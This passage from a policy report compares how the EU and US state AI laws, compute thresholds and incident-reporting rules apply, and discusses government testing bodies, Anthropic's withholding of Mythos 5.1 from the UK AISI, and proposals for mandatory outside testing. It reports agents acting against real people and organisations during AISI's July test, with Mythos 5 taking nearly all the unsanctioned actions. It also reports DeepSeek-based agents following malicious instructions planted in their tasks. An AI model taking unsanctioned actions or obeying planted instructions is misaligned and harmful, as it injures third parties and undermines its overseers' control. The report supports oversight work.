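California's rules may also become stricter. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor told state agencies on 18 September to draw up AI safety regulations. Two months later the state released its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a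 think tank, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. An effect within the United States, at least, seems likely, because two other states have already copied California's definitions.

### One model under each regime

The model from the earlier calculation, which needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls into the EU's strictest class unless its provider objects successfully.

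The same model is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, because its training used only 36% of the computation required to qualify as one. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it or report an incident that it causes, although California and Illinois encourage developers to report such incidents.

More training could bring the model to the threshold, because the state laws add the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. It would take another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1.8 times the first total. The American and European totals are not quite comparable. The Commission also counts computation spent on generating private training data, which does not appear in the state laws, while the states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

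California's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of its law. They protect employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk from any foundation model, including one below the threshold. If the company behind this model had also trained a larger one, an employee responsible for managing such risks could warn the attorney general about the smaller model, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

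The testing bodies in Washington and London have no size threshold. If the developer agreed, they could examine the model, or one a hundred times smaller that seemed dangerous.

Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that some frontier models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. California's legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", but its definition evidently leaves some of them out. A company may follow the rules for those models anyway, but California could not penalise it for stopping.

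By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered and whether developers can tell before training if theirs will be. These criteria favour a compute threshold over capability tests, so the department may well propose a lower threshold instead of a different measure.

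### A cyberattack that costs €300 million

Suppose an AI agent attacks 60 European and American companies that use the same accounting software. Each company loses €5 million, for a total of €300 million, and nobody dies.

Under the AI Act, the attack would be evidence of a systemic risk, and a loss of this size across dozens of companies would probably count as a significant impact. The Commission would still have to show that the danger meets the other two parts of the definition. The provider would have to report the attack if it amounted to serious harm to property.

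The case is quicker to decide under the state laws, because at $1.20 to the euro the damage is $360 million, well below their $1 billion threshold. Some of that damage may not count. The laws include intangible property but exclude any fall in a company's share price, and they don't specify how to treat lost sales. An official also can't add together the damage from several attacks, since it must come from a single incident.

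That answer applies to the damage already done, but "catastrophic risk" refers to what could foreseeably happen. If 400 companies use the software, a similar attack on all of them would cost €2 billion. A developer that learned of the first attack could hardly call the larger one unforeseeable, and its own framework might then require stronger safeguards.

It is less clear whether the developer has to report the first attack. The state laws require a report of harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A state official could argue that the €300 million was the first part of a €2 billion risk. The developer would reply that no catastrophe had materialised, and a court would probably find the developer's reading more natural.

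All this assumes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the agent ran on the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model, the state laws would not require a report even if the damage reached $2 billion. The numerical thresholds in these laws make many cases easy to decide, but they lead to bad decisions in some of them. The EU's vaguer wording would let the Commission act on both the smaller model and the smaller loss, though it would have to argue its case at greater length.

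### Federal testing in the United States

The US government's main body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to work with companies through voluntary agreements.

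A government can test a model without the developer's agreement if anyone can download its weights. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI independently tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which could not refuse the tests or choose which versions were used. It found that agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The lack of a legal right to access therefore hardly matters for open models, though testers still cannot see the developer's records.

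The federal government has other ways to put pressure on developers of closed models. Anthropic worked with American officials for two weeks in June 2026 while an export order kept its newest models off the market. Agreement under such an order is voluntary only in a narrow sense. But an export control is a crude substitute for a testing law, because it stops everyone from using a model when the government may only need to examine it.

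### The British institute and Mythos 5.1

AISI's work shows how much a government can learn when developers give it access voluntarily. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published joint reports on both. In 2026, AISI published its results on Mythos Preview while only selected organisations had access to the model.

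Approved partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so AISI's July test of the model was not a pre-release test. During the test, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI published its own account on 4 August. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI. That article and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) both report that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

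A company in a voluntary arrangement does not have to explain a refusal, but there is a reasonable case for refusing. Mythos 5.1 was an update to a model that AISI had already tested, and Anthropic reserved it for verified organisations. More testing could have delayed security improvements that those organisations wanted. After the July test, a developer might also want better monitoring before handing over a stronger model with the filters off.

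AISI can answer most of this from its own results. Its two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview showed that an update can change the finding that matters most to a security agency. Anthropic advertised improvements in cybersecurity and biology, two fields in which AISI has tested models for years. Mythos 5 had also taken nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the July test, which was a good reason to check whether its successor behaved better.

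AISI has the stronger case for testing Mythos 5.1, though perhaps not for delaying its release. AISI and Anthropic could have agreed on a short offline test of cyber skills and rule-breaking. They continued to cooperate after the refusals. On 23 October, Anthropic published its analysis of the July incident alongside an independent report from AISI, but that report covered the older model. If developers choose which models AISI sees, its published results will come to cover only the models that companies were comfortable sharing.

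### Proposals for more outside testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed replacing some of this discretion with law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

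The waiting period would be long enough for a serious evaluation, such as the one in the sample request under Article 92. It would also cover internal use, where the Commission's powers are most uncertain. Evaluators in the laboratory could intervene as early as the teams Hungary has proposed for the EU. But the plan would help AISI less, because an American law would presumably name American testers.

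David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because a company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and rules modelled on Anthropic's practices would suit Anthropic best.

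Still, the objection applies much more to some versions of the plan than to others. The state laws already impose their heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, and a federal law could do the same. The power to block training would also most affect the companies with the largest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's criticism would be stronger if the law let incumbents choose the evaluators or write the tests. Anthropic's refusals in September are a better argument for compulsion than against it, because even a company that favours outside testing will sometimes decline it.

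A federal law could also replace parts of the state laws. California's does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three state laws allow the state to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

Governments have made less progress together. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

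The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the main question open, because Anthropic could sign the Call and still say that testing Mythos 5.1 in Britain had not been appropriate. The promise would be stronger if it named the testers, gave them a minimum period before release and required companies to publish their reasons for any refusal. In the meantime, the shared alerts may be more useful, since a prompt warning of an incident like the Medicare breach would not require anyone to hand over a model.
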